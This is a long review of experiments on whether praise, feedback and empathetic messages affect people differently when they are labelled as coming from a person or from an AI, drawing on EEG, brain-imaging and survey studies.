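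Here, knowing that the praise came from a machine may have helped preserve its effect. Someone who assumes that a computer has no opinion of them won't wonder why it is congratulating them on something so simple. Undeserved praise of this kind could even bring a larger gain when it comes from a machine than when it comes from a person. But Mishra, like Reeves and Nass, took the human results from an earlier study, so the contrast is only suggestive.

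Another experiment from the same period fits poorly with Mishra's explanation. In *Criticism or Praise*, Bracken, Jeffres and Neuendorf (2004) had 134 students read 30 trivia facts on a computer and then answer questions about them. The computer praised or criticized each student, either aloud or in text. The researchers predicted from Meyer's research that criticism during an easy task would make students feel more capable, since people tend to criticize failure only when they expected better. As predicted, students criticized in text rated their own ability higher than praised students rated theirs. They were also more interested in the task for its own sake, remembered more and thought the computer was more intelligent.

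These students seem to have read expectations into a computer's remarks, which Mishra's participants did not do. But they may have tried harder after being criticized, which could also explain why they remembered more. Bracken and colleagues had expected criticism to make students remember less. They also had no group with neutral feedback, so their results can't establish whether criticism helped or praise did harm. Together, the two studies leave open whether adults judge a machine's praise by what it implies.

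### Strong emotions from a simulated disaster

Most of these experiments reveal more about opinions than about feelings. Argasiński (2026), in *The Machine Can Say It but Cannot Hear It*, measured feelings in detail, though he did not study praise. He placed 20 adults in a virtual-reality rescue after a bus crash at an airport. As they assessed the victims, the system staged six distressing events in random order, including an explosion, an aggressive bystander and a pregnant victim having a miscarriage. He based the events on interviews with 104 paramedics and firefighters.

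Participants rated their emotions at the start and after each event. Their feelings were much less pleasant after every event, with average drops of 1.1 to 1.7 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. The emotions also suited the events. On seven-point scales, anger rose by about 2.1 points after the bystander event, fear by 1.8 after the explosion and sadness by 2.4 after the miscarriage. A simple statistical classifier could identify the event from one person's emotion ratings 35 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent by guessing.

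Argasiński treats the events as emotional messages from a machine to a person. The events show that people can feel strongly about something they know to be artificial, as they do when they cry at a film. Praise may be different if its value depends on whether anyone means it, and the participants had no reason to think that the system meant anything by an explosion. Argasiński did not compare the events with neutral ones or with events that a person controlled, and some of the drop in pleasantness may have come from the disaster scene as a whole.

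His bodily measurements are more relevant to research on praise. Participants did not report feeling more aroused after any of the events. Their skin conductance, a common measure of arousal based on sweating, rose most clearly after the explosion. It did not detectably change after the miscarriage, which caused the largest drop in pleasantness. Skin conductance seemed to respond more to sudden, loud events than to upsetting ones. A written compliment is neither sudden nor loud, so someone could enjoy it a lot without their skin conductance changing.

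## Brain responses to compliments attributed to people and machines

The brain's electrical activity responds to a single word within a fraction of a second, even though a written compliment may leave skin conductance unchanged. Since 2014, Sebastian Schindler, Johanna Kissler and their colleagues in Germany have used this activity to study how people react when a person or a machine judges their personality. Unlike almost all the flattery experiments, theirs include both a supposed human sender and neutral feedback, so they can test whether praise has a weaker effect when it is attributed to a machine.

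### How the experiments work

In *It's all in your head*, Schindler, Wegrzyn and colleagues (2014) asked 16 students to describe themselves on camera. They told the students that a stranger next door would watch the video and judge their personality, and that in another part of the experiment a computer would pick adjectives at random. To make the story believable, an assistant led the supposed stranger to the next room, and the software looked like a program for communicating online.

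Each adjective appeared on the screen in black, then turned blue or purple a second or two later. The colour supposedly showed whether the sender had endorsed the word as a description of the student, so endorsing a flattering word amounted to a one-word compliment. In fact, software made every decision at random, except that it always rejected twenty extremely negative words, which a stranger would be unlikely to choose.

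The words and decisions were the same on average for both senders, so a difference in the brain's response should come from who the students thought was judging them. But the timing differed slightly, because the computer always took a second and a half to respond, while the supposed stranger's response time varied, as a real person's would. The students were also only moderately convinced that the stranger was real, rating this 3.4 on average on a five-point scale.

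Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. The response to one word is too small to distinguish from other brain activity, so researchers average the recordings from many words of the same kind. One feature of these averages, the early posterior negativity, is a dip in voltage over the back of the head, beginning about 200 milliseconds after something appears. It is larger for things that attract attention, including emotional words. Another feature, the late positive potential, is a rise in voltage, usually over the top of the head, beginning at about 400 milliseconds. Researchers associate this rise with evaluating what one has seen, relating it to oneself and storing it in memory.

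Both signals can grow in response to insults as well as compliments, so a larger signal suggests that a message mattered more to someone, but not that they enjoyed it more.

### A person, ChatGPT and a "conscious" AI

Peters and colleagues, whose team includes Schindler, adapted this method to chatbots. Their 40 participants were mostly women in their early twenties. Each met another young person, and the two introduced themselves on camera. The participants then read about two AIs that would supposedly judge them from a transcript of the recording. One was ChatGPT, and the other was AICA-2, which the researchers had invented and described as conscious.

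All the feedback was again random, but the participants now had some reason to take a machine's opinion seriously, because ChatGPT and AICA-2 had supposedly read the conversation that the human judge had taken part in. In the 2014 experiment, participants were told that the computer chose words without knowing anything about them.

Each sender gave feedback on 60 adjectives, with a coloured circle after each one to indicate a positive, neutral or negative evaluation. After every 20 adjectives, the participants answered ten questions about how far the sender could think, act and feel. They rated the person as 2.4 standard deviations more conscious than ChatGPT and 2.0 more conscious than AICA-2, which scored only 0.4 above ChatGPT. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether people respond differently to a person and a machine, but it provides only weak evidence on whether a machine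 that seems conscious has more effect than one that doesn't.

At the end, participants rated how pleasant and how arousing they found each kind of feedback from each sender. The table shows the main results in standard deviations. The middle column averages over the three senders, and the last column averages over the three kinds of feedback.

| Measure | Positive compared with neutral feedback | Person compared with ChatGPT |
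|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 0.75 higher | No detectable difference |
| Arousal | No detectable difference | 0.55 higher |
| Early posterior negativity | No detectable difference | 0.18 larger, on the left side only |
| Late positive potential | 0.37 larger | 0.38 larger |

On none of the four measures did Peters and colleagues find a significant interaction, the statistical sign of blunting.

This is not very informative for arousal and the early posterior negativity, because positive feedback did not detectably raise either of them above the level for neutral feedback. There was no clear effect of praise that attributing it to a machine could weaken. The other two measures are more informative because praise did affect them.

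The clearest result is in the late positive potential, which was larger for feedback from the person, whatever its content. Positive feedback increased it by a roughly similar amount for every sender. The label therefore affected the overall response but did not detectably blunt the effect of praise, as in case B of the invented ratings.

However, the signal is noisy, and the sample of 40 people was small. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, the experiment would probably have detected the difference if praise from both AIs had no effect on the signal. But it would more likely than not have missed the difference if the AIs' praise had increased the signal half as much as the person's did.

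The pleasantness ratings are harder to interpret. Before collecting any data, Peters and colleagues predicted that the difference between positive and negative feedback would be largest for the person, smaller for AICA-2 and smallest for ChatGPT. The average ratings followed this pattern, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The statistical test also covered every combination of three senders and three kinds of feedback, which made it less sensitive to blunting specifically. A test comparing only the gain from praise between the person and ChatGPT might have given a clearer answer.

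The way the researchers collected these ratings could also have hidden a weaker emotional response to machine praise. Participants looked back over the whole session and rated "positive feedback" from each sender, rather than rating each compliment as it arrived. They may naturally have called positive feedback pleasant simply because it was positive. If they did, all three senders would get similar ratings even if participants had enjoyed the person's compliments more.

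The circles were also strange compliments, because each sender's list mixed attractive and unattractive traits, and it isn't obvious what a positive evaluation of an unattractive trait means. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that they did not clearly explain what a positive decision was based on. They also did not ask participants how well each adjective described them, so some of the praise may have seemed plainly wrong.

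### Does a machine that seems conscious get more attention?

Peters and colleagues found no clear advantage for praise from a person over praise from ChatGPT, even though participants perceived the person as much more conscious. The person's praise should have had such an advantage if praise works only when people see a mind behind it. Perceived consciousness may instead have affected how much early attention participants paid to feedback of any kind.

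The early posterior negativity was slightly larger for AICA-2 than for ChatGPT, by about 0.16 standard deviations, and did not detectably differ between AICA-2 and the person. Participants who saw a bigger difference in consciousness between the two AIs also tended to show a bigger difference in this signal, with a correlation of 0.43. The late positive potential showed no such relationship.

The correlation comes from an analysis that the researchers had not planned. They also found differences between the two AIs at electrodes nearer the front of the head, but they chose those electrodes after looking at the data. Both results need to be repeated with new participants, because researchers who examine many possible patterns are likely to find some by chance.

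AICA-2 differed from ChatGPT in other ways besides its supposed consciousness. Most participants had probably used ChatGPT before, while AICA-2 was new to them and they had to sign a usage agreement for it. An unfamiliar system that seemed important might attract attention even from someone who doubted that it was conscious.

The comparison between the person and the AIs has a similar problem, because participants had met the person face to face but had only read about the AIs. Some of the stronger response to the person could come from that meeting rather than from a general preference for human feedback. Peters and colleagues reply that earlier experiments found stronger responses to a human sender even when participants never met the sender. They also suggest that participants may have noticed that some of the random feedback was implausible and held this against the AIs more than against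 the person.

### Earlier experiments with a random computer

Some of the group's earlier experiments did find that a human sender increased brain responses to emotional messages more than to neutral ones. In the 2014 experiment, Schindler and colleagues measured the response to each adjective while it was still black, before the students learned whether it supposedly described them. Negative words produced a larger late positive potential than neutral words when students expected a person's verdict, but the kind of word made no detectable difference when they expected the computer's random choice.

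Words seem to have a weaker emotional effect when they come from a machine, but this was clearest for criticism. Positive words from the "person" also drew a somewhat larger response than neutral ones, but with only 16 students the difference could easily be due to chance. The early posterior negativity showed a similar interaction, and again no single comparison was clear enough to explain it.

A larger experiment gave better evidence about positive words. Schindler, Vormbrock and Kissler (2019), in *Emotion in Context*, told 33 people that they would receive feedback from a psychotherapist, from an ordinary person and from a computer acting at random. Both positive and negative words produced a larger late positive potential than neutral words when people awaited feedback from the ordinary person, but not when they awaited it from the computer.

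The results for the psychotherapist make this harder to explain. Emotional words made no detectable difference when people expected feedback from the psychotherapist, who was supposedly also human and better at judging personality than the layperson. If people respond more to emotional words whenever a human is judging them, the psychotherapist should have had the same effect as the layperson. Perhaps people paid such close attention to an expert that even neutral words seemed important, or perhaps the experiment missed a real effect.

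Schindler and colleagues also ran a version in which 30 people read each word without knowing whether a person or the computer would judge them on it. Positive words still produced a larger late positive potential than neutral ones, so people respond to positive words even before they know who might be describing them. The sender made no detectable difference.

All these measurements concern anticipation, since someone who sees the word "kind" while awaiting a stranger's verdict may hope for a compliment but has not received one. Schindler and colleagues report that in their experiments on the feedback itself, emotional feedback also had a larger effect when it seemed to come from a person. They saw this in the early posterior negativity or in the P3, a response at around 300 milliseconds that researchers associate with evaluating information and making decisions.

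These results seem to conflict with those of Peters and colleagues, but the machines were different. The earlier computer supposedly knew nothing about the participants, so its approval carried no information about them. People might respond less to its compliments for that reason, even if a machine that could judge character would move them as much as a person. They might also respond less to a person who picked adjectives by rolling dice. In the new experiment, the AIs supposedly had something to base their opinions on, and the interaction disappeared.

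This explanation is attractive but unproven. The experiments also presented the feedback differently, and with samples this small, an interaction can appear in one experiment but not the next by chance.

### A computer that can judge character

To separate the effect of a sender's being human from the effect of its competence, researchers need a machine that people think can judge them properly. *Meaning in words*, a doctoral dissertation (Schindler, 2016), describes an experiment that compared feedback from a person with feedback from a "socially intelligent" computer of supposedly similar expertise. The brain still processed the person's feedback more strongly, including in frontal areas and in areas involved in bodily sensation. Schindler concludes that whether the sender seems human matters most.

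*Attending to Eliza* (Schindler, Miller and Kißler, 2019) compared brain responses to feedback from a supposed psychotherapist, a layperson and a random computer. From about 150 milliseconds after the feedback appeared, early signals, including the early posterior negativity, increased with the sender's supposed expertise. The late positive potential was larger for feedback from either person than from the computer, and larger for positive or negative feedback than for neutral feedback.

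Together, these experiments suggest that feedback from a chatbot could get more attention if people thought the chatbot was a good judge, but feedback from a person might still get more. This is an effect of the source label on feedback in general, and it doesn't show that praise has a weaker emotional effect when people know it comes from a machine.

*Attending to Eliza* also shows why blunting is hard to measure with these signals. Feedback from the supposed psychotherapist produced a large P3 even when the word was neutral, which leaves less room for praise to increase it. Praise from an expert could therefore raise the P3 less than praise from a layperson, even if people valued the expert's praise more.

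### Attention and reward

Functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen, can locate activity deep in the brain better than EEG can. In *Attributed social context and emotional content recruit frontal and limbic brain regions* (2019), Schindler, Kruse and colleagues used it to study 32 people who thought their feedback came from another participant or from a random computer. Feedback from the "person" activated a broad network of areas used in thinking about others. But positive feedback increased activity in the striatum, which helps process rewards, and in the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, regardless of the supposed sender.

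Positive feedback seemed rewarding whether it came from a person or a computer, although the source affected how much people thought about the sender. This resembles the 1997 finding that people enjoyed compliments they had been told were random. Activity in the striatum is the closest of the group's brain measurements to a measure of pleasure, but it is only indirect evidence of how someone feels. With 32 participants, the study could also have missed a smaller reward response to the computer.

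A stronger response to a human sender may also include worry. In the brain-imaging experiment in *Look who's judging*, 16 people with high social anxiety and 16 with low social anxiety received positive or negative feedback on their performance from a person or a computer. The high-anxiety group reported more arousal and anxiety, especially when the feedback was negative or came from a person. They also showed more activity than the low-anxiety group in brain areas associated with thinking about oneself and sensing one's own body when a person rather than the computer judged them.

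For an anxious person, then, praise from a machine could be both less exciting and less uncomfortable. This may help explain why participants in the 2026 experiment found feedback from a person more arousing but no more pleasant. Peters and colleagues did not measure social anxiety, so their data can't show whether this explanation is right.

None of these experiments used the sort of praise chatbots give. A chatbot usually comments on something its user has just written, often with reasons, while these participants saw a single word change colour or a circle appear. With so little to respond to, they may have paid more attention to the sender than they would with a full reply. But such brief feedback also leaves out the warmth and detail that can make a person's compliment memorable, so the experiments could understate what a machine's praise lacks.

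## Supportive messages labelled as human or AI

Several teams have tested whether people value fuller supportive messages less when they think an AI wrote them. The messages mostly offer validation, with some praise.

### The test on Koko

On Koko, a peer-support service, people described stressful situations and strangers replied through a chatbot. In *Towards an Artificially Empathic Conversational Agent for Mental Health Applications*, Morris, Kouddous and colleagues (2018) first had the chatbot answer some posts by finding a reply that someone had written to a similar post and presenting it as its own. Users rated 79 per cent of these recycled replies "good" or "ok", but they preferred fresh replies from their peers. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the source, because the recycled replies sometimes fitted badly, as when one addressed a male user as a girl.

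The team then ran a controlled experiment with 1,284 new users, in which peers wrote every reply. The chatbot told about two-thirds of the users that someone had replied to their post, and told the rest that the reply was its own idea. Of the users who thought a peer had written the reply, 60.6 per cent rated it "good", compared with 51.6 per cent of those who thought the chatbot had. This nine-point gap has a margin of error of about six points either way, so it is probably real but could be small.

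Part of this effect may come from how the chatbot introduced itself. Before showing "its" reply, it wrote, "I'm just a robot and I'm still learning, but here's a thought." Morris and colleagues hoped this modesty would make users more forgiving, but concede it may have made them more critical. The chatbot also said it was helping "while you wait for responses", which made its reply sound like a stopgap. The team could not check whether users believed what the chatbot told them.

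A rating of "good" is also an assessment of the reply, and only weak evidence of how the user felt. Koko asked its users to help one another feel supported and understood, so many of them probably had that goal in mind when they rated a reply.

### Separating the author from the label

In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) varied whether a human or an AI wrote a message separately from whether it was labelled as human or AI. They asked people to record themselves describing a complicated situation in their lives. One participant had just lost a job, and another was looking after a badly injured partner.

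Some participants then received a reply from another participant, whom the researchers had asked to make the recipient feel understood. Others received one from Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, which had instructions to respond with empathy at a similar length. The researchers told some participants that their reply came from a person and others that it came from Bing Chat, regardless of its actual source, so some of these labels were false.

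The main outcome was how heard participants felt. They rated how far the reply made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for, and the researchers averaged the six ratings. *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean course page on statistics, reanalyses the team's data from 455 people. The table shows approximate averages for the four groups, calculated from the differences on that page.

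| Feeling heard (1–7) | "From a person" | "From Bing Chat" |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| Bing Chat wrote it | 6.1 | 5.4 |

Participants felt more heard by replies written by Bing Chat than by replies written by a person, with average ratings of 5.74 and 5.17, a difference of 0.57 points. But they felt less heard when they thought Bing Chat was the author, with averages of 5.13 for the AI label and 5.81 for the human label. That difference of 0.68 points is about half a standard deviation. The AI label lowered ratings by about the same amount whether Bing Chat or a person had written the reply.

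These two effects explain why honest labels produced almost a draw. Compared with a human reply labelled as human, an AI reply labelled as AI gains 0.57 points for its wording and loses 0.68 for its label:

**0.57 − 0.68 = −0.11**

That is less than a tenth of a standard deviation and was not statistically distinguishable from zero in the experiment. In a news release (2024) from the University of Southern California, where the team worked, Wakslak describes the two effects as essentially cancelling out.

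These effects may not cancel out elsewhere. The human writers were untrained strangers, and a close friend or a counsellor might have written something much better. A more capable chatbot might have done better than the strangers by a wider margin. The loss of 0.68 points is more relevant than the tie to whether knowing the source weakens a message, because it comes from comparing the same kinds of message under different labels.

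Independent raters later scored the content of the replies, giving Bing Chat 5.8 for emotional support and the human writers 4.6. The human writers scored higher on practical suggestions, by 4.3 to 3.3. Some of Bing Chat's support was praise, such as calling one participant "very brave and compassionate" and telling another that they had "a good heart". The label effect therefore applies to messages that contained some praise. The researchers did not vary the praise, however, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from it.

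The AI label lowered participants' sense of connection to the author by 0.93 points, but their rating of how accurately the reply captured their situation by only 0.32. A reader could accept that Bing Chat had summarized the problem well and still feel little connection to it. Some of the difference may be due to the questions, since asking people how close they feel to Bing Chat is odder than asking how close they feel to a person.

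According to USC, participants who received replies written by the AI felt more hopeful and less distressed. But learning that an empathetic reply came from an AI made people uneasy. So both the words and the label seem to have affected people's feelings as well as their opinions of the reply.

### Nine experiments on empathy

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine experiments with 6,282 people for *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*. An AI wrote every reply, and the researchers varied only whether it was labelled as human or AI.

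In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, Zhao (2025) describes and repeats the first experiment. Participants wrote about a recent emotional experience and then waited 60 seconds. While they waited, the researchers told some that an AI was generating a reply and others that another participant was writing one. Both groups waited the same amount of time, so an instant reply could not reveal that it came from an AI.

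In the original study, the human label raised ratings of empathy by 0.34 standard deviations and ratings of "positive resonance", a combined measure of mutual warmth, energy and trust, by 0.43. Zhao, using a newer AI model and 272 people, found differences of 0.47 for empathy and 0.37 for positive resonance. These effects are moderate. With a difference of 0.34, a randomly chosen person from the "human" group would give a higher rating than one from the "AI" group about 60 per cent of the time.

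In Zhao's experiment, replies labelled as AI still scored 8.5 out of 10 for empathy, compared with 9.2 for the same kind of reply labelled as human. Because both scores are near the top of the scale, they may understate the difference.

Rubin and colleagues also asked about participants' own feelings. People who thought a person had replied felt more supported and reported more positive emotions and fewer negative ones. The pattern held across different reply lengths, delays and AI models. These reports are more direct evidence of an emotional effect than ratings of the message are.

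### Suspecting that AI helped

Some participants in the "human" groups suspected, without prompting, that the other person had used AI. An AI had in fact written the entire reply. The more participants suspected AI use, the less empathetic and supportive they found the reply. As in earlier experiments, these doubts may have made the label's effect look smaller than it was.

But the low opinion may have caused the suspicion. Someone who finds a reply bland may conclude that a machine helped write it. Zhao found no clear link between suspicion and empathy ratings, though the sample was much smaller than the original study's. Zhao also wonders whether people now mind less about others using AI to help them write.

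In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 people rated medical advice that was randomly labelled as coming from a human, an AI, or a human working with an AI. Compared with the "human" advice, they rated the "AI" advice 0.27 standard deviations lower for empathy and the joint advice 0.26 lower. This suggests that believing AI was even partly involved can make a message seem less empathetic.

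### Waiting for a person

Rubin and colleagues also let people choose between an immediate reply from an AI and a later one from a person, and many chose to wait. *The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, an earlier version of the research with five experiments, reports that some were willing to wait up to two years. They were willing to wait just as long for a person who would only read about their experience and not reply.

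Someone who answers "two years" is probably stating a principle, since few people in distress can use a reply that comes so late. The willingness to wait for someone who will read but not reply is more revealing, because that reader offers no words that an AI could match or improve on. According to *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, an article from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, people who waited expected a human to understand them better, share their feelings, care more and make them less lonely. People who chose the AI mostly wanted a quick answer or were curious.

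*AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, summarizes such research as "two dueling effects and a paradox". The two effects are that people rate AI-written language as more empathetic than human-written language, but rate a message as less empathetic when they think an AI wrote it. The paradox is that people still prefer human empathy, even when they rated the AI's higher or have to wait for the human's.

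The paradox is less puzzling if people rate the message they have just read, but also consider whom they want to know about their troubles when they choose a source. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* points out that most experiments assign people a source, and that good replies from an AI are of little use to people who would never ask for them. However, people's preferences don't show how they would feel afterwards, since someone might wait a week for a stranger's reply and find it disappointing.

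### Closeness in a longer conversation

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, studied a longer exchange. In the experiment on labels, 334 students in Germany swapped answers with a partner to eight personal questions, such as one about their most treasured memory. Real students had written some of the partner's answers in advance, and Google's PaLM 2 model had written the others in the role of invented students. The researchers told each participant either that the partner was a person or that it was an AI.

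At the end, participants rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles with increasing overlap. Those who thought their partner was human averaged 4.17, and those who thought it was an AI averaged 3.72. The 0.45 gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation, smaller than the loss in feeling heard that Yin and colleagues found.

Much of the gap in closeness was there before the personal questions began, when participants gave a first rating knowing only their partner's name, age, home and subject of study. Closeness then rose by 1.21 points with a supposed human and by 1.03 with a supposed AI, so only about 0.18 points of the final gap arose during the conversation. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

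Kleinert and colleagues preferred to analyse the final ratings, because the early ones already reflected the attitudes to AI that they wanted to study. That makes sense for measuring how close people end up feeling. But the increase from the early to the final ratings is more informative about whether a conversation has less effect when the partner is a machine, and it was similar for both labels.

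Participants also wrote less to a supposed AI, averaging 182 words compared with 198, much as students did in Shechtman and Horowitz's 2003 study. People who wrote more tended to feel closer. Kleinert and colleagues suggest that people are less motivated to engage with an AI and so form a weaker bond. It is equally possible that people who felt less close had less to say.

The data do not establish the claim in the paper's title that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". Participants who thought their partner was human felt closer to the AI's characters than to the real students (4.48 versus 3.85), but a test found no clear evidence that this advantage depended on the label.

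Another problem with the AI label was that the supposed AI claimed to be 25 and studying at a university, which might make any machine seem fake. The experiment by Yin and colleagues provides some evidence against this concern. Their human writers mentioned personal experiences more often than Bing Chat did, which should have made the human-written replies seem especially false when labelled as AI. Yet the label did not weaken those replies more than it weakened Bing Chat's.

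### No feeling, no effort, or no liking for AI?

Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) give the most common explanation for the label effect. People think AI can't truly feel, care or invest emotionally in a relationship, and these qualities make social support work. This is the mind-perception view applied to comfort instead of praise.

In the most direct test of the label's effect, Rubin and colleagues had an AI write replies that emphasized understanding the person's emotions, sharing them, or caring about the person's well-being. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, replies that emphasized understanding seemed about equally empathetic under either label, while those that emphasized shared feeling or care seemed more empathetic when labelled as human. People seem willing to believe that a machine understands them, but not that it shares their feelings or cares about them.

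Zhao's results suggest the same pattern. The label clearly affected ratings of shared feeling and care, but its effect on ratings of understanding was smaller and uncertain. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors, and Needs?* (2026) reports interviews with chatbot users that also fit this pattern. Almost all the interviewees regarded a chatbot's empathy as a simulation, and most said it differed from human empathy in shared feeling and caring. They still found some value in it, and one said that you can "fake yourself into believing" in the empathy so that it becomes more comforting.

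Another explanation is effort. Morris and colleagues suggest that a supportive reply means a lot partly because someone listened, thought about your situation and took the time to write. An AI makes no comparable effort, however good its reply. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* similarly explains why suspected AI help matters, tying authenticity to the belief that someone has invested time and emotion.

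The effort explanation is plausible but almost untested. Rubin and colleagues varied the delay before a reply and the label effect persisted, but delay is not the same as effort. A direct test would tell people that a human had spent either ten seconds or ten minutes on the same message. If effort is what matters, the ten-second message should have little more effect than one labelled as AI. People are willing to wait for someone to read their message without replying, which suggests that they value a person's attention.

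People may also simply dislike AI. Yin and colleagues asked participants how they felt about Bing Chat, apparently on a scale from −3 to 3. Among people with a neutral attitude, the AI label reduced feeling heard by about 0.90 points. The loss was smaller for people who liked Bing Chat, at 0.49 points for an attitude score of 1 and only 0.08 for a score of 2.

This pattern does not prove that dislike causes the label effect. People who like a chatbot may also believe that it understands or cares about them, which would fit the mind-perception view equally well. The label's effect on connection did depend on how much agency and experience participants attributed to Bing Chat, though the evidence was weaker for feeling heard. People may also have liked Bing Chat more because they had just enjoyed a reply they thought it had written.

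The medical experiment gives better evidence of general distrust of AI. The AI label lowered ratings of the advice's reliability by 0.28 standard deviations, about as much as it lowered ratings of empathy. Advice can be reliable without any feeling behind it, so AI's lack of feelings can't easily explain that result. People found the advice equally easy to understand under every label, so they weren't marking the AI down on everything. The label effect on supportive messages probably combines some general distrust of AI with a more specific doubt that it cares.

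### A lower response is not blunting

All these experiments compare human and AI labels on supportive or personal messages, and none includes a neutral message under each label. They show that people respond less to support when they think it comes from an AI, but not whether the AI label blunts the effect of support or lowers responses to any message.

When Koko's chatbot was not offering a reply of its own, it acknowledged each post with "Thanks for sharing" and passed it on. If Yin and colleagues had included a neutral message like this, blunting could have been anywhere from zero to the full 0.68 points, depending on how much the AI label also lowered that message's rating.

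Two results give a rough idea of what such an experiment might find, but they point in different directions. Rubin and colleagues found that labelling a message as human or AI mattered when the message expressed care, but hardly at all when it expressed understanding. Expressing care therefore seems to add less warmth when the message comes from an AI. But messages of understanding are themselves supportive, so they are not a neutral baseline for this comparison.

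In the other result, from Yin and colleagues, Bing Chat's replies were more emotionally supportive than the human ones and made people feel more heard by about 0.6 points under either label. This advantage did not shrink when participants thought Bing Chat was the author, as it should have if an AI label blunted emotional support. However, the margin of error is about half a point, so the label could have removed most of the advantage without the experiment detecting it. The human writers also gave more practical advice, so the two sets of replies differed in more than warmth.

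## Experiments in which the AI label did little or helped

In some experiments, the AI label made little difference to how people responded to support, and in a few, people felt better when they thought a machine was helping them. Most of these experiments, like those that found a penalty, concern advice or validation more than praise.

### Advice about a breakup

In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) had 641 people rate advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending. Volunteers wrote 50 of the texts and GPT-4 wrote the other 50. The researchers told some raters that people had written the advice, told others that an AI had, and told a third group nothing about the author. Each rater read five texts drawn at random from all 100, so many of the labels were false.

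Raters scored each text's overall quality and three aspects of its empathy: whether the author seemed to recognize the friend's emotions, to have felt or lived through something similar, and to want to engage with the friend's troubles. GPT-4's advice scored higher than the human advice on quality and on two of the three aspects of empathy, whatever the label. The label had no statistically significant effect on any of the four scores.

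Festor and colleagues then ran a second experiment with 500 people and a more prominent label. The table shows the quality ratings from both.

| Overall quality (1–5) | "Human" label | "AI" label | Loss under AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | |
| Human advice | 3.64 | 3.52 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4 advice | 4.13 | 3.91 | 0.22 |
| **Second experiment** | | | |
| Human advice | 3.67 | 3.28 | 0.39 |
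| GPT-4 advice | 4.13 | 3.95 | 0.18 |

The label may still have had an effect in the first experiment. The average was lower under the AI label than under the human label on all four scores and for both kinds of text. The researchers also used a stricter threshold for significance than most psychologists do, and the label's effect on quality would have been significant under the usual one.

Many raters had also missed the label. The researchers excluded 288 of the 931 participants in the first experiment because they could not correctly recall their instructions afterwards. In the second experiment, every page repeated the label next to an icon of a person or a robot. This time the AI label lowered the quality rating by 0.31 points on average and the rating of shared feeling by 0.33, or about a quarter of a standard deviation each. The other two scores also fell, but not by enough to pass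 the strict threshold.

Festor and colleagues suggest that the penalty may appear only when people can't overlook the label, which fits the difference between their two experiments. They also point to their choice of texts, which had little in them to remind readers of a machine. They had picked the advice that earlier readers found most human-sounding, and GPT-4 had written its share under instructions to seem human.

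Their other explanation is that GPT-4's writing contains such strong signs of empathy that these outweigh what people expect from an AI. This could explain why its advice kept its lead, but the label can lower an AI's score without erasing its lead. In the second experiment, GPT-4's advice scored 3.95 and human advice 3.67 when both were labeled honestly, even though the AI label had lowered GPT-4's score by 0.18 points.

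*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which a total of 556 people compared AI and human replies to other people's experiences. They rated the AI's replies as more compassionate even when they knew who had written them, though knowing the source could have reduced the AI's lead.

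All these raters were onlookers. Nobody in the breakup experiments was going through the breakup, and the quality question asked how satisfied they would be if they were. Their answers are judgements of a text, so they are weak evidence of how comforting it would feel to receive.

### People who wanted an AI and people who did not

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), each participant recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then assigned partners at random, regardless of that choice, and truthfully told participants whether they had an AI or a person. Each pair exchanged text messages for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and the main analysis covers 944 people.

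About two-thirds had asked for the AI. Those of them who got it were 1.2 points more satisfied on a seven-point scale than those who got a human stranger, and they found the conversation more enjoyable and more empathetic. Among people who had asked for a person, the AI had no clear advantage in enjoyment or empathy, but those who got it were still about half a point more satisfied than those who got a person. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the result.

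Differences in the AI's replies do not seem to explain why the two groups responded differently to it. Shi and colleagues had a language model grade the replies, and it rated them equally empathetic whether or not the participant had wanted an AI. But participants were not randomly assigned a preference, and those who asked for the AI already thought more highly of it, so the experiments can't show that choosing makes support feel better.

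These results also cannot isolate the effect of knowing the source, because the AI partner was a real AI and behaved differently from the human listeners. It wrote an average of 57 words per message, compared with their 15. Participants also wrote longer messages to the AI than to a person, perhaps only because they were matching the length of what they received. In the older experiments, participants said less to a supposed machine.

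The results help interpret the paradox that people prefer human empathy but rate an AI's higher. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, participants saw the AI's replies only when they asked for them, so the study doesn't show how they would have reacted to unwanted ones. The experiments by Shi and colleagues suggest they would have been less impressed.

After the conversation, participants said whom they would want to talk to next time. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1 per cent chose an AI, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues emphasize that contact with an AI makes people more willing to return to one. But the group sizes show that about 68 per cent of the first group and 62 per cent of the second had asked for an AI before the conversation. Most of the gap therefore comes from people who became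 more willing to talk to a stranger after doing so, perhaps because strangers were much less judgemental than they had expected. This comparison is approximate because the wording of the question changed slightly.

A longer experiment gives better evidence of a shift towards AI. The researchers worked with OpenAI and had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues with rose from 31.6 to 43.2 per cent among people assigned personal topics, and from 24.9 to 34.4 per cent among those who could talk about anything. It hardly changed among people assigned impersonal topics. All the participants knew they were using ChatGPT, and this did not prevent the increase in the first two groups.

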